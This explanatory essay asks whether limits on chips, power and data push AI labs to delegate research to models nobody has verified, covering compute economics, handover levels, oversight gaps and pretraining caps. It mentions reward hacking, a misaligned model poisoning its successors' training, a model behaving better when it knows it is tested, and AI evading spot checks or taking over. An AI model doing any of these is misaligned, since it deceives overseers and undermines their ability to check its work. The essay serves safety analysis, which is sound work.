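# Do limits on chips, power and data push AI labs to hand research to models they cannot yet verify?

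## What AI research runs on, and what handing it to a model means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do AI research and development to produce more capable AI models. Most of these are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers, first until the model predicts text well and then until it does useful tasks. The companies, often called labs, need four things that can each run short: specialised chips, electricity to run the chips, data for the models to learn from, and researchers to decide what to try.

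AI models have recently begun to do research work themselves. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems. The dispute is about whether shortages of chips, power and data push labs to rely on AI systems for research before anyone can tell if those systems are trustworthy.

### One idea on its way through a lab

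Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if worked mathematics came at the end of its training data instead of being scattered throughout. A person first has to choose this idea from among dozens of others, which takes time and judgement (researchers call the judgement "taste") but almost no chips. The next step is to write a program to reorder the data and an evaluation to test whether reasoning has improved. This is also labour, and either a person or an AI system can supply it.

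Then the lab tests the idea by training a handful of small models with the old ordering and a handful with the new one. It repeats the comparison at several sizes to see whether the advantage grows or fades. Compute is the computing work that chips can do, counted in operations or chip-hours, and the part used for tests like these is *experiment compute*. Labs test on small models because a full-size test would take about as much compute as training the final model, but a trick that works on small models may do nothing for a large one.

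If the results hold up, the new ordering goes into the large run that produces an actual model. That run uses *training compute* and most of the data, and it can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Engineers watch it for hardware faults and for signs that the learning has gone wrong. At the end, someone has to judge whether the model is better, whether the reordering made it better, and whether the lab should build on the result.

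Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI trends, sorts the work at a frontier lab into six phases and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as catching and fixing a failing training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole research loop, so a lab that only speeds up its code-writing gains less than it might hope.

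Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw the chain as a diagram of what feeds into what. Written as functions, it comes to

$$\dot{A} = f(A, L, C, E, K), \qquad C = g(A, T, D).$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the lab's methods and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which they improve. That rate depends on human labour $L$, the capabilities $C$ of the models that help with the research, experiment compute $E$, the compute $K$ for running those models, and how much the lab has already discovered. Capabilities in turn depend on the methods, training compute $T$ and data $D$. Electricity enters through $E$, $K$ and $T$ rather than as a separate variable, because chips need power to run and a power shortage is therefore a compute shortage.

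### Getting more out of the same chips

*Algorithmic progress* means better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Cunningham and colleagues define the efficiency $A$ as the inverse of the training compute a lab needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so $A$ rose 700-fold on this measure.

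Multiplying physical compute by these gains gives *effective compute*, $A \times T$. A lab that doubles its training compute and also finds methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. If its chip supply doesn't grow, its effective compute only triples. The measure is convenient but rough, because the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the model, and matching an older model at text prediction is weak evidence of skill at harder tasks. Forecasters still extrapolate the trend in effective compute. Epoch AI objects that people can only estimate by intuition how much effective compute it would take to match the best human researchers.

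Chan, Winter and colleagues use a broader term, software advances, which also includes better research management and synthetic data (training data that models generate). A lab can use an improved model for research almost at once, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. When AI systems improve AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*.

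Better methods are worth more to a lab that is short of chips, because they are its main remaining way to grow. But the lab needs experiment compute to find them, and that compute comes from the same limited supply of chips.

### AI labour comes out of the same pool

Running a finished model takes *inference compute*. A lab uses it to serve customers and to run the model internally as an agent, which writes and runs code over many steps towards a goal. Having a model do research therefore takes compute. OpenAI reports its researchers' use of agents in dollars of inference per day, at the prices it charges customers. Anthropic says that carrying out an experiment now takes hardly any human time but still takes compute.

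In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips. Their sample ledger lists research, service to customers, internal inference and the monitoring of other models in one column of GPU-hours (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip). These uses compete for the same chips, so giving more hours to one leaves fewer for the others.

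So a chip shortage also leaves a lab with fewer AI agents to do research. Still, an agent might save compute by choosing better experiments or by finding a bug before a run starts. *Uplift*, the factor by which AI help multiplies the work of human researchers, could be large even if the agents themselves use a lot of compute. But their work still has to be tested. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, stresses that ideas and compute depend on each other, since a lab gains little from ideas it cannot test or from chips when it has nothing worth testing. How far labour can replace compute depends on the shape of the function $f$ above, which people disagree about a good deal.

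A shortage of data works differently, because a lab can make up for it with more compute. Once it has used up the good text on the internet, it can have models write more, or it can give them problems with checkable answers and let them learn from their own attempts. The second method also requires someone to build the problems. Chan, Winter and colleagues attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding to this method, but leave open how far it extends to fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow and noisy.

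### Degrees of handover

*Handover* means letting AI systems choose, run and judge research with little human checking. It comes in degrees. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing of value | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Looks things up, suggests ideas, polishes text | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
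| 3, collaborates | Does large portions to close instructions | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Finishes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

One incident that Anthropic describes looks like level 4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude, the company's model, to investigate, giving it a little text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another until it isolated an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. The engineer had picked the problem, and anyone could see whether the jobs stopped crashing.

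Which task an AI does matters more for trust than how much of the task it does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, separates the execution of research from its review and from decision-making. Execution includes work such as writing code and preparing data. Review means monitoring agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their goals, plans and results. Decision-making consists of direction-setting, which is choosing questions and experiments, and authorization, which is approving steps that would do serious or lasting damage if they were wrong, such as releasing a model or loosening the oversight of agents. A lab where AI writes all the code and people read it carefully has handed over only execution. If other models read the code instead, the lab has handed over review too.

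On most such scales, choosing the objectives is the last task to pass from people to AI. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper that presents an open model for mathematics and search, uses its own five-level scale. At the fourth level, AI plans and carries out work towards goals that people set, and at the fifth it also picks the goals. The paper recommends rating each task separately, because tasks in one workflow can be at different levels. Pistillo and colleagues warn that averages can mislead, because people might still take part in most of a company's research while AI leads every task in one line of it, where the loop has already closed.

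None of this makes delegation alarming by itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, compare it with high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine instructions and still get roughly what they intended. They worry instead about the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automation widens the gap if people lose touch with the code, or if agents produce more than anyone can read. It could also narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check the work and giving them better tools for doing so.

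### What "unverified" means

An *unverified model* is one for which nobody has adequate evidence that it will do the research honestly and as intended. Such a model may still be trustworthy, and it may be highly skilled at research.

A lab that wants such evidence can start with a single piece of work. If an agent reports that it has made a training program run twice as fast, someone can time the program and confirm that its output has not changed. Other work is much harder to check. An agent might report that a new training method makes models more honest, but a method that taught models to hide their dishonesty better might produce the same test scores. And if an agent recommends dropping a line of research, there may never be a result to check the recommendation against.

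The lab can also check the model that produced the work, to judge how it will behave in the cases nobody inspects. The evidence comes from tests, records of the model's past conduct and study of its internal workings. Anthropic used such evidence to argue that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and that this conclusion would carry over to later models within a stated scope. Models outside that scope need a new argument. METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's case in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic wrote a further report for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) also reviewed.

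Checking a model's work can partly replace verifying the model, and vice versa. A lab that checks every piece of work thoroughly can use a model it doesn't trust, though this takes a lot of human time. A lab with good reason to trust the model can accept most of its work unchecked. Spot checks are a compromise, but they are good evidence about the rest of the work only if the model can't tell which pieces people will check. The main danger is that a lab uses an unverified model and doesn't check its work either.

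### Three links that can each fail

The claim that limits push labs into handing over research too early is a causal chain.

The first step in the argument is that a lab faces a binding limit. A shortage is a *binding limit* when it keeps a lab from buying as much as it wants at current prices. High prices alone don't qualify, because a lab that pays a lot for chips but can buy as many as it wants at that price is not short of them. A lab can face a binding limit on chips but not on power, and a limit can bind one lab but not its rival.

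For the next link in the chain to hold, the shortage must lead the lab to rely more on AI models for research. The lab could instead run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers, rent chips from somebody else or accept slower progress. If it would have delegated just as much research with plentiful chips, its handover is no evidence for the chain, however far it has gone.

The lab also has to hand research to models before anyone can check whether they are trustworthy. This link fails if methods of checking keep up with the models, or if people keep reviewing the work and making the large decisions until those methods catch up.

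Those who think scarcity is dangerous accept all three links. Those who think it gives labs more time for safety accept that limits constrain labs, but deny that labs can respond by handing much research to models, because a chip shortage also restricts the models doing the research. Their view also assumes that labs would use the time for *alignment research*, which aims to make models reliably do what people intend and to check that they do, and not only for *capabilities research*, which aims to make models more able. Those who blame competition agree that labs will rely on models they cannot yet check, but deny that shortage is the reason, so whether limits constrain labs matters little to their argument.

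## The case that limits push labs to rely on AI researchers too early

A lab that can't get more chips can still improve its models by finding better methods, and AI systems can help it look for them. This is the main argument that shortages are dangerous, and two others add to it. Compute growth may slow around 2030, which would give labs a reason to automate research before then. And when human-made data runs short, labs train new models on material that older models have written and graded. The case combines claims from several authors, most of whom were writing about something other than scarcity. It also needs a further premise to show that labs would leave AI researchers' work unchecked.

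### Better methods in place of more chips

*Will we have AGI by 2030?* gives growth rates that suggest how much a lab would have to make up. (Benjamin Todd wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.) Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and better methods have made each unit three times as effective annually, so effective compute has grown twelvefold a year.

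If chip supply stopped growing, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, from better methods. To return to the old twelvefold pace, a lab would need to get all the growth from methods. Because these gains multiply, it would have to find improvements about 2.3 times as fast (log 12 / log 3). If training compute still doubled every year, it would have to find them about 1.6 times as fast.

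People alone are unlikely to supply that. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think that after full automation, efficiency gains at the present pace could grow an AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, because the same chips can run more copies of a cheaper model. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The AI workforce could therefore grow even if chip supply did not, though it would have to share the chips with its own experiments.

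A lab in that position gains most from AI researchers that reduce the number of experiments it has to run. If it can test only ten ideas out of a hundred, choosing those ten better helps it more than having another hundred ideas. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. The argument from scarcity is most worrying here, because a lab that acted on such predictions would be handing over direction-setting, which is especially hard to check.

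### When scarcity steers invention

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, firms look for inventions that use less of it. Hicks was thinking of high wages and labour-saving machines. For an AI lab, the expensive input is chips and the invention is a training method that needs fewer of them. W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that firms want to cut total costs, so a dollar saved on a cheap input is worth as much as a dollar saved on an expensive one.

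Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) gets around this objection by asking which inventions would earn the most. When an input is scarce, the goods it makes sell at a high price, and this rewards inventions that make the input more productive. But a plentiful input offers inventors a bigger market, since there is more of it to improve. Let $Z$ be the supply of compute, $L$ the supply of research labour, and $V_Z$ and $V_L$ the values of inventions that make each of them more productive. Holding existing technology fixed, the model gives

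$$\frac{V_Z}{V_L} \propto \left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and halving compute relative to labour doubles the relative reward for making compute go further. That is Hicks's prediction. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half. The same halving then cuts the relative reward by about 30 percent, and inventors turn to the plentiful input instead. The switch comes at σ = 1.

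In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), W. Walker Hanlon describes a historical case in which inventors focused on the plentiful input. The American Civil War cut British mills off from much of their usual cotton, so they turned to lower-quality Indian cotton. Inventors responded with machines that made Indian cotton easier to use.

An AI lab may turn to AI researchers in either case. If σ is below 1, the lab wants compute-saving methods and may use AI to find them. If σ is above 1, it wants more productive research labour, which now largely means better AI agents. But when σ is low, extra researchers are a poor substitute for the chips they would need to test their ideas, so the incentive to find compute-saving methods rises most when additional labour is least able to find them.

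The model also treats the supplies of the two inputs as independent, but a chip shortage makes AI labour scarce too. Acemoglu's later paper, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), is more useful here. In it, scarcity of an input encourages technology that lowers the value of an extra unit of that input and discourages technology that raises that value.

AI agents may well raise the value of chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects the price of compute to move towards the value of what one more AI worker produces. An H100, a common AI chip, rents for around $2 an hour and, by Todd's estimate, can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Compute prices had historically fallen about 30 percent a year, but in early 2026 they rose 30 percent in four months, which Todd says may be a blip. If AI workers did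 cause the rise, then by Acemoglu's reasoning a chip shortage would discourage labs from adding more of them. But a shortage would encourage labs to add AI researchers that get the same results from fewer experiments. The case that scarcity pushes labs towards AI researchers therefore depends on how much of AI's help comes from reducing the number of experiments needed.

### A window that may close around 2030

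A limit can affect what labs do before they reach it. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in the essay *Situational Awareness*, under the heading "It's this decade or bust". The essay argued that much of the growth in effective compute came from rapidly rising spending, which can't keep multiplying once a single training run costs something like a trillion dollars, and that AGI was therefore more likely to arrive in the late 2020s than in any later period of the same length. Aschenbrenner also expected automated AI research to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

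In an article for 80,000 Hours, Todd argues that investment and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so by then either AI sustains its own progress or progress slows. Todd calls this a simplification, and the 2025 version of the article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, allowed for hybrid scenarios.

The forecasts imply that labs have an incentive to automate research before chip growth slows, though neither predicts what labs will do. Suppose a lab needs ten times its present effective compute to train a model that can run its research. At twelvefold growth a year, it gets there in 11 months. If chip growth has stopped and methods still improve threefold a year, it needs 25 months, or longer if the lack of chips also slows the search for methods. A lab that crosses the threshold before the slowdown has a workforce that can keep improving its methods, while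 a lab that just misses has to wait and can't shorten the wait by spending more.

So far the slowdown has not come. OpenAI measures its models' *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had saturated it by September 2026. In the updated article, Todd expects the main drivers of progress to continue until at least 2028.

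But one of those drivers now has less room to grow. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. In 2024 this took a tiny fraction of training compute, so labs could expand it much faster than their chip supply grew. It now takes more than half, so it can only grow about as fast as total training compute.

Automation is also arriving before the supposed deadline. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, the share of its research and development that AI completes on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects forecasts from people inside the labs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic's Jack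 Clark gives a 60 percent chance that AI development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

These dates fit the closing-window argument, but they would look the same if the labs had never thought about 2030 and just wanted automated researchers as soon as possible. The earlier automation comes, the less a limit at the end of the decade can explain it.

### Models that write and grade their successors' lessons

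A shortage of data leads to AI involvement more directly, because the substitute for human-made data is data generated by models. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028.

80,000 Hours describes the usual way round this. A lab gives a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keeps only the solutions that reach the right answer, and trains the next model on them. That model can solve harder problems, and its solutions are used to train the one after it. As long as a program can check the answers, the check adds information the model didn't have, so the process isn't circular. The data is also in some ways better than internet text because it includes the reasoning.

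Business strategy and good writing have no such program. Todd suggests that AI can grade the answers there, since judging a strategy is easier than thinking of a good one. Models then both produce and review the material that shapes their successors. If the writer and the grader share a bias, such as a preference for reports that sound confident, nothing in the loop will remove it. Chan and colleagues worry about a worse version, in which a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) "poisons" the development of its successors.

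People can still break the loop by choosing the problems, auditing samples of the grades and testing the finished model. The more of this a lab does, the less it relies on an unverified model here.

Scarcity is also unlikely to be the main reason labs train this way. Todd says that pretraining growth slowed somewhat because more effective ways to improve models had appeared, not because pretraining had stopped working. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. Labs would have that problem even with unlimited human text.

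### What a cap on pretraining might do

A recent dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic gives an unusually concrete example of a limit that redirects effort. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone.

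Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. Kaplan welcomes the loss data but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit, one being that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show how large the omission is. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures from the post, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks:

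| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan expects labs to respond to such a cap by using more reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models, which could be less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in even one environment's rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. More training in that environment makes the problem worse.

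A little evidence suggests that smaller base models turn out more misaligned. Anthropic used automated audits to score four models from the same round of training for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the scores from the smallest and weakest base model to the largest and strongest: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The comparison covers only four models, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so its good score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

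Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this, but argues that the models used as monitors improve too, and that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped would be riskier.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns that labs could spend the time under a cap looking for better ways to train. This is similar to the argument from scarcity, which holds that a lab puts its effort into research when it has to stop pursuing another way to make progress.

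But a cap on pretraining loss would be voluntary, and it would not reduce a lab's supply of chips. The lab could use the compute freed from pretraining for reinforcement learning, experiments and AI researchers. A shortage of chips frees no compute. Among the physical limits, the cap is most like a shortage of data, which also holds back pretraining while the chips keep running. So the example is good support for the argument about data, but weaker support for the one about chips.

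### Why a lab would skip the checks

All of this gives labs reasons to use AI researchers, but no reason to stop checking them. A lab short of chips could let AI propose experiments and have people approve them, or keep a new model out of research until people had the evidence to judge it.

To get from scarcity to unverified handover, one has to add that waiting costs the lab more than it expects to lose by relying on a bad model. Let $v$ be the cost to the lab of a month's delay, $m$ the number of months a proper check would take, $p$ the probability that the check would find a serious fault, and $h$ the loss the lab itself would suffer if it relied on the faulty model. Roughly, the lab skips the check when

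$$v \times m > p \times h.$$

A shortage can raise $m$, because tests also need chips. It can raise $v$ if AI researchers have become the lab's main way of making progress, or lower $v$ if those researchers sit idle because they can't run experiments. The loss $h$ excludes harm to anyone outside the lab, so a lab might skip a check that would be well worth doing for society as a whole.

Much of $v$ also comes from competition with rivals. When a shortage slows every lab equally, each loses less ground from a month's delay. The incentive is strongest for a lab that is short of chips while its competitors are not, and in that case it is hard to tell whether scarcity or competition creates the incentive.

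A lab could also stop checking without deciding to. Lermen, who does not argue from scarcity, cites studies of other kinds of automation in which people checked less and less after the first few rounds of output turned out fine. The volume of work makes this worse. Ten thousand agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second would write about a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words, a ratio of roughly 10,000 to one. Lermen expects the ratio to reach roughly a million to one by 2030, assuming the number of agents grows with the supply of compute, by about 3.3 times a year. If chips ran short, the gap would widen more slowly.

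Labs can also decide to wait. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, although Todd had said earlier that year that there was not enough compute available to sustain the company's growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait a set number of days after training each new frontier model before using it for AI research, so that people can evaluate it first.

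## The case that limits slow progress and buy time for alignment

People who think limits buy time point out that a lab with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers. They add that ideas are worth little until someone tests them, which also takes chips. They also argue that alignment research may need fewer chips than capabilities research, and that slower progress leaves more time to study each model before the next one arrives. Critics answer that a shortage may only delay progress, which then comes all at once when the shortage ends.

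### AI researchers become more expensive too

A chip shortage raises the cost of AI researchers but not of human ones, so people become relatively better value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in an economic model where research tasks go either to people or to copies of the best AI model, which run on a fixed stock of compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) describes the advantage of having more compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which lets it run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel.

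The change in relative cost may be too small to affect what labs do. By Todd's figures, a chip costs $2 an hour and runs ten AI workers, so each worker costs 20 cents an hour. If chips became ten times as expensive, each worker would cost $2 an hour, still far below a researcher's wage. But when a lab can't get more chips at any price, rent understates what it gives up to run an AI researcher, because those chips could have done other work.

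A lab that loses chips could protect its research by serving fewer customers, but this may not free enough chips. In Dean and Larsen's example of how a lab might divide its chips, capabilities research takes 64 percent and customers take 19 percent, so even serving no customers wouldn't make up for losing a third of the lab's chips.

### Ideas that wait for a test

Tom Davidson sets out the sceptic's argument as a short dialogue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A *software intelligence explosion* would be recursive self-improvement that gets faster and faster without extra hardware.

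The sceptic says that machine learning is empirical. Researchers can't work out in advance which ideas will succeed, so they have to run experiments, which take compute. Careful planning can get somewhat more out of that compute, but beyond a certain point, having more AI researchers write code doesn't help. The advocate of an intelligence explosion accepts that compute limits how fast research can go, but thinks labs could stay at that limit and that it could be very fast. The sceptic replies that ideas get harder to find. After the easy improvements, each new one takes more experiments, so a lab with fixed compute slows down.

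Suppose a lab's chips can test 100 ideas a month and its staff come up with 80. Adding AI researchers raises the number of ideas to 800, but the lab can still test only 100. If one idea in 20 works, it finds five improvements a month. Once the success rate falls to one in 50, it finds two, however many researchers it has. AI researchers can raise the success rate by choosing better ideas, but only as far as they can tell good ideas from bad ones without testing them.

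Anthropic's recent record looks a little like this. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) notes that METR found the company's overall progress had doubled in a year, while staff informally reported that AI tools made them twelve times as productive. O’Shei's explanation is that engineers can now prepare and debug experiments in hours instead of days, but still need cluster time, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works. The gap could also arise because staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

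Tadepalli gives a further reason to think compute matters. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the company would also have had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more compute. Allowing for that brings AI's share below half. One formula that Tadepalli uses, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

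where $E$ is again experiment compute, but $L$ now covers AI as well as human labour. Halving $E$ alone slows progress by 27 percent. If AI systems do all the research and they lose half their chips too, progress slows by 50 percent. A shortage therefore does much more damage once AI has taken over the labour.

Researchers disagree about how far extra labour can make up for missing tests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that labour is a good substitute for compute in its baseline model, but almost no substitute if progress depends on experiments at the scale of frontier models. Davidson doubts that compute would stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages, partly because better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. But in a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to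 the prediction of very fast progress. A reader of the talk added that academics and open-source developers far outnumber the staff of the top labs but have achieved much less, presumably because they lack compute. This comparison is weak evidence at best, since the labs also hire many of the strongest researchers and keep their methods secret.

### Does alignment research need fewer chips?

If AI systems speed up capabilities research, alignment researchers may run out of time. One answer is that the same systems can speed up alignment research, perhaps by more, because a lack of compute slows capabilities research more. Much current alignment research uses far less compute than a frontier training run, and purely theoretical work needs hardly any. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that alignment researchers mainly struggle to turn vague concerns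 into precise questions and to decide which questions matter. More chips would help little with either task.

The formula above can show how large the advantage might be. Suppose the exponent on compute is 0.45 for capabilities research but only 0.15 for alignment research (the second number is illustrative). If a lab's experiment compute halves and its research labour stays the same, capabilities research slows by 27 percent and alignment research by 10 percent. The lab then does about 23 percent more alignment research for each step in capabilities than before.

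But this assumes that the shortage leaves labour alone. If AI systems do the research in both fields, they lose half their chips too, and both fields slow by half. The advantage disappears. So the claim that AI labour becomes scarce along with chips undercuts the claim that a shortage favours alignment, except where people do the alignment research. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow to rely on. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

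A lab could still protect alignment research. In Dean and Larsen's example, all research other than capabilities research takes 4 percent of the chips. Doubling that would reduce the share for capabilities research by only a sixteenth. Whether a lab would do this depends more on its priorities than on how much compute alignment research needs.

Some alignment research also needs a lot of compute. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers searched one of the company's models for "features", the internal patterns that stand for particular concepts. They thought that finding all of them would probably take much more compute than training the model had. *The Sweet Lesson* discusses safety methods that improve with compute, including reward models, which score another model's answers during training. When researchers used a larger reward model, the model trained on its scores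 strayed less from what they wanted. A lab short of chips would have to use a smaller reward model.

Other alignment research can't start until a frontier model exists. Researchers have to wait for a new model to be trained before they can study how it behaves when its input suggests nobody is watching, so a shortage that delays the model delays the study by just as long. That delay does no harm by itself, because nobody needs the results before there is a model to apply them to. The amount of alignment research people can finish between one model and the next matters more.

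### Longer gaps between models

Some of that research takes time no matter how many chips or workers a lab has. *A note about differential technological development* separates work that many people can do in parallel from serial work, in which each step builds on the one before, and argues that the serial work holds alignment back. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up simply because models become more capable. Some forecasters use that assumption to argue that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. If they are wrong, a few extra months between models are worth more.

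Carlsmith thinks time matters even if AI systems do most of the alignment work. He expects the first years of a delay to help most, because researchers can start with the easiest useful work.

How much longer the gaps would get depends on whether a limit slows the growth of compute or stops it. *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), from the Chinese business and technology outlet Huxiu, considers an extreme case in which the United States finishes the data centres now under construction and then builds no more. Capacity levels off around 2028 at 2 to 2.5 times today's. But each year new chips do about twice as much computing for the same electricity, and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore still grows about sixfold a year, down from a rate of 12- to 15-fold.

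Suppose each new generation of models needs ten times the effective compute of the last:

| What happens to supply | Yearly growth in effective compute | Months between generations |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and methods keep their recent pace | 12-fold | 11 |
| Power stops growing, but chips become more efficient | 6-fold | 15 |
| Compute stops growing | 3-fold | 25 |
| Compute stops growing and methods improve more slowly | 2-fold | 40 |

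Even a complete freeze on new American data centres would add only about four months per generation. Stopping all growth in compute would add 14 months or more. If the sceptic is right that ideas get harder to find, the last row is more realistic than the third. A lab with fixed compute can't keep up its pace by running more experiments each year, as a lab with growing compute can.

Labs may also give up some of the extra time by shortening their training runs. Davidson pointed out in the 2023 talk that a lab whose methods have improved 10,000-fold could train its next model for one month instead of three. The lab would use only three times less compute and have the model two months sooner.

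Dean and Larsen propose limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027, a cut of more than three-quarters for the lab in their example. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use it to set up more lasting rules.

A longer gap also doesn't require a lab to study its new model before relying on it. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare caps like Dean and Larsen's with rules that bar a lab from using a model for AI research until it reaches a certain age. A chip shortage is more like a cap, because it slows research but still lets the lab start using its newest model the day training ends.

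*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute away from capabilities research gives people more time to build up safety knowledge before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to the risks at each level for longer. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. For the same loss of service to customers, the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by no more than one additional percentage point. In this model, almost all the benefit comes from doing more safety research, which a shortage does not bring about.

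### What builds up behind a limit

The argument that limits buy time fails if labs later rush to make up for the delay. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an *overhang* exists to the extent that leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. Better chips and methods could accumulate while a limit lasts. If labs then rushed to use them, alignment researchers would have gained time while models were weak and lost it when models were strong. According to the essay, the later time is more valuable because researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with.

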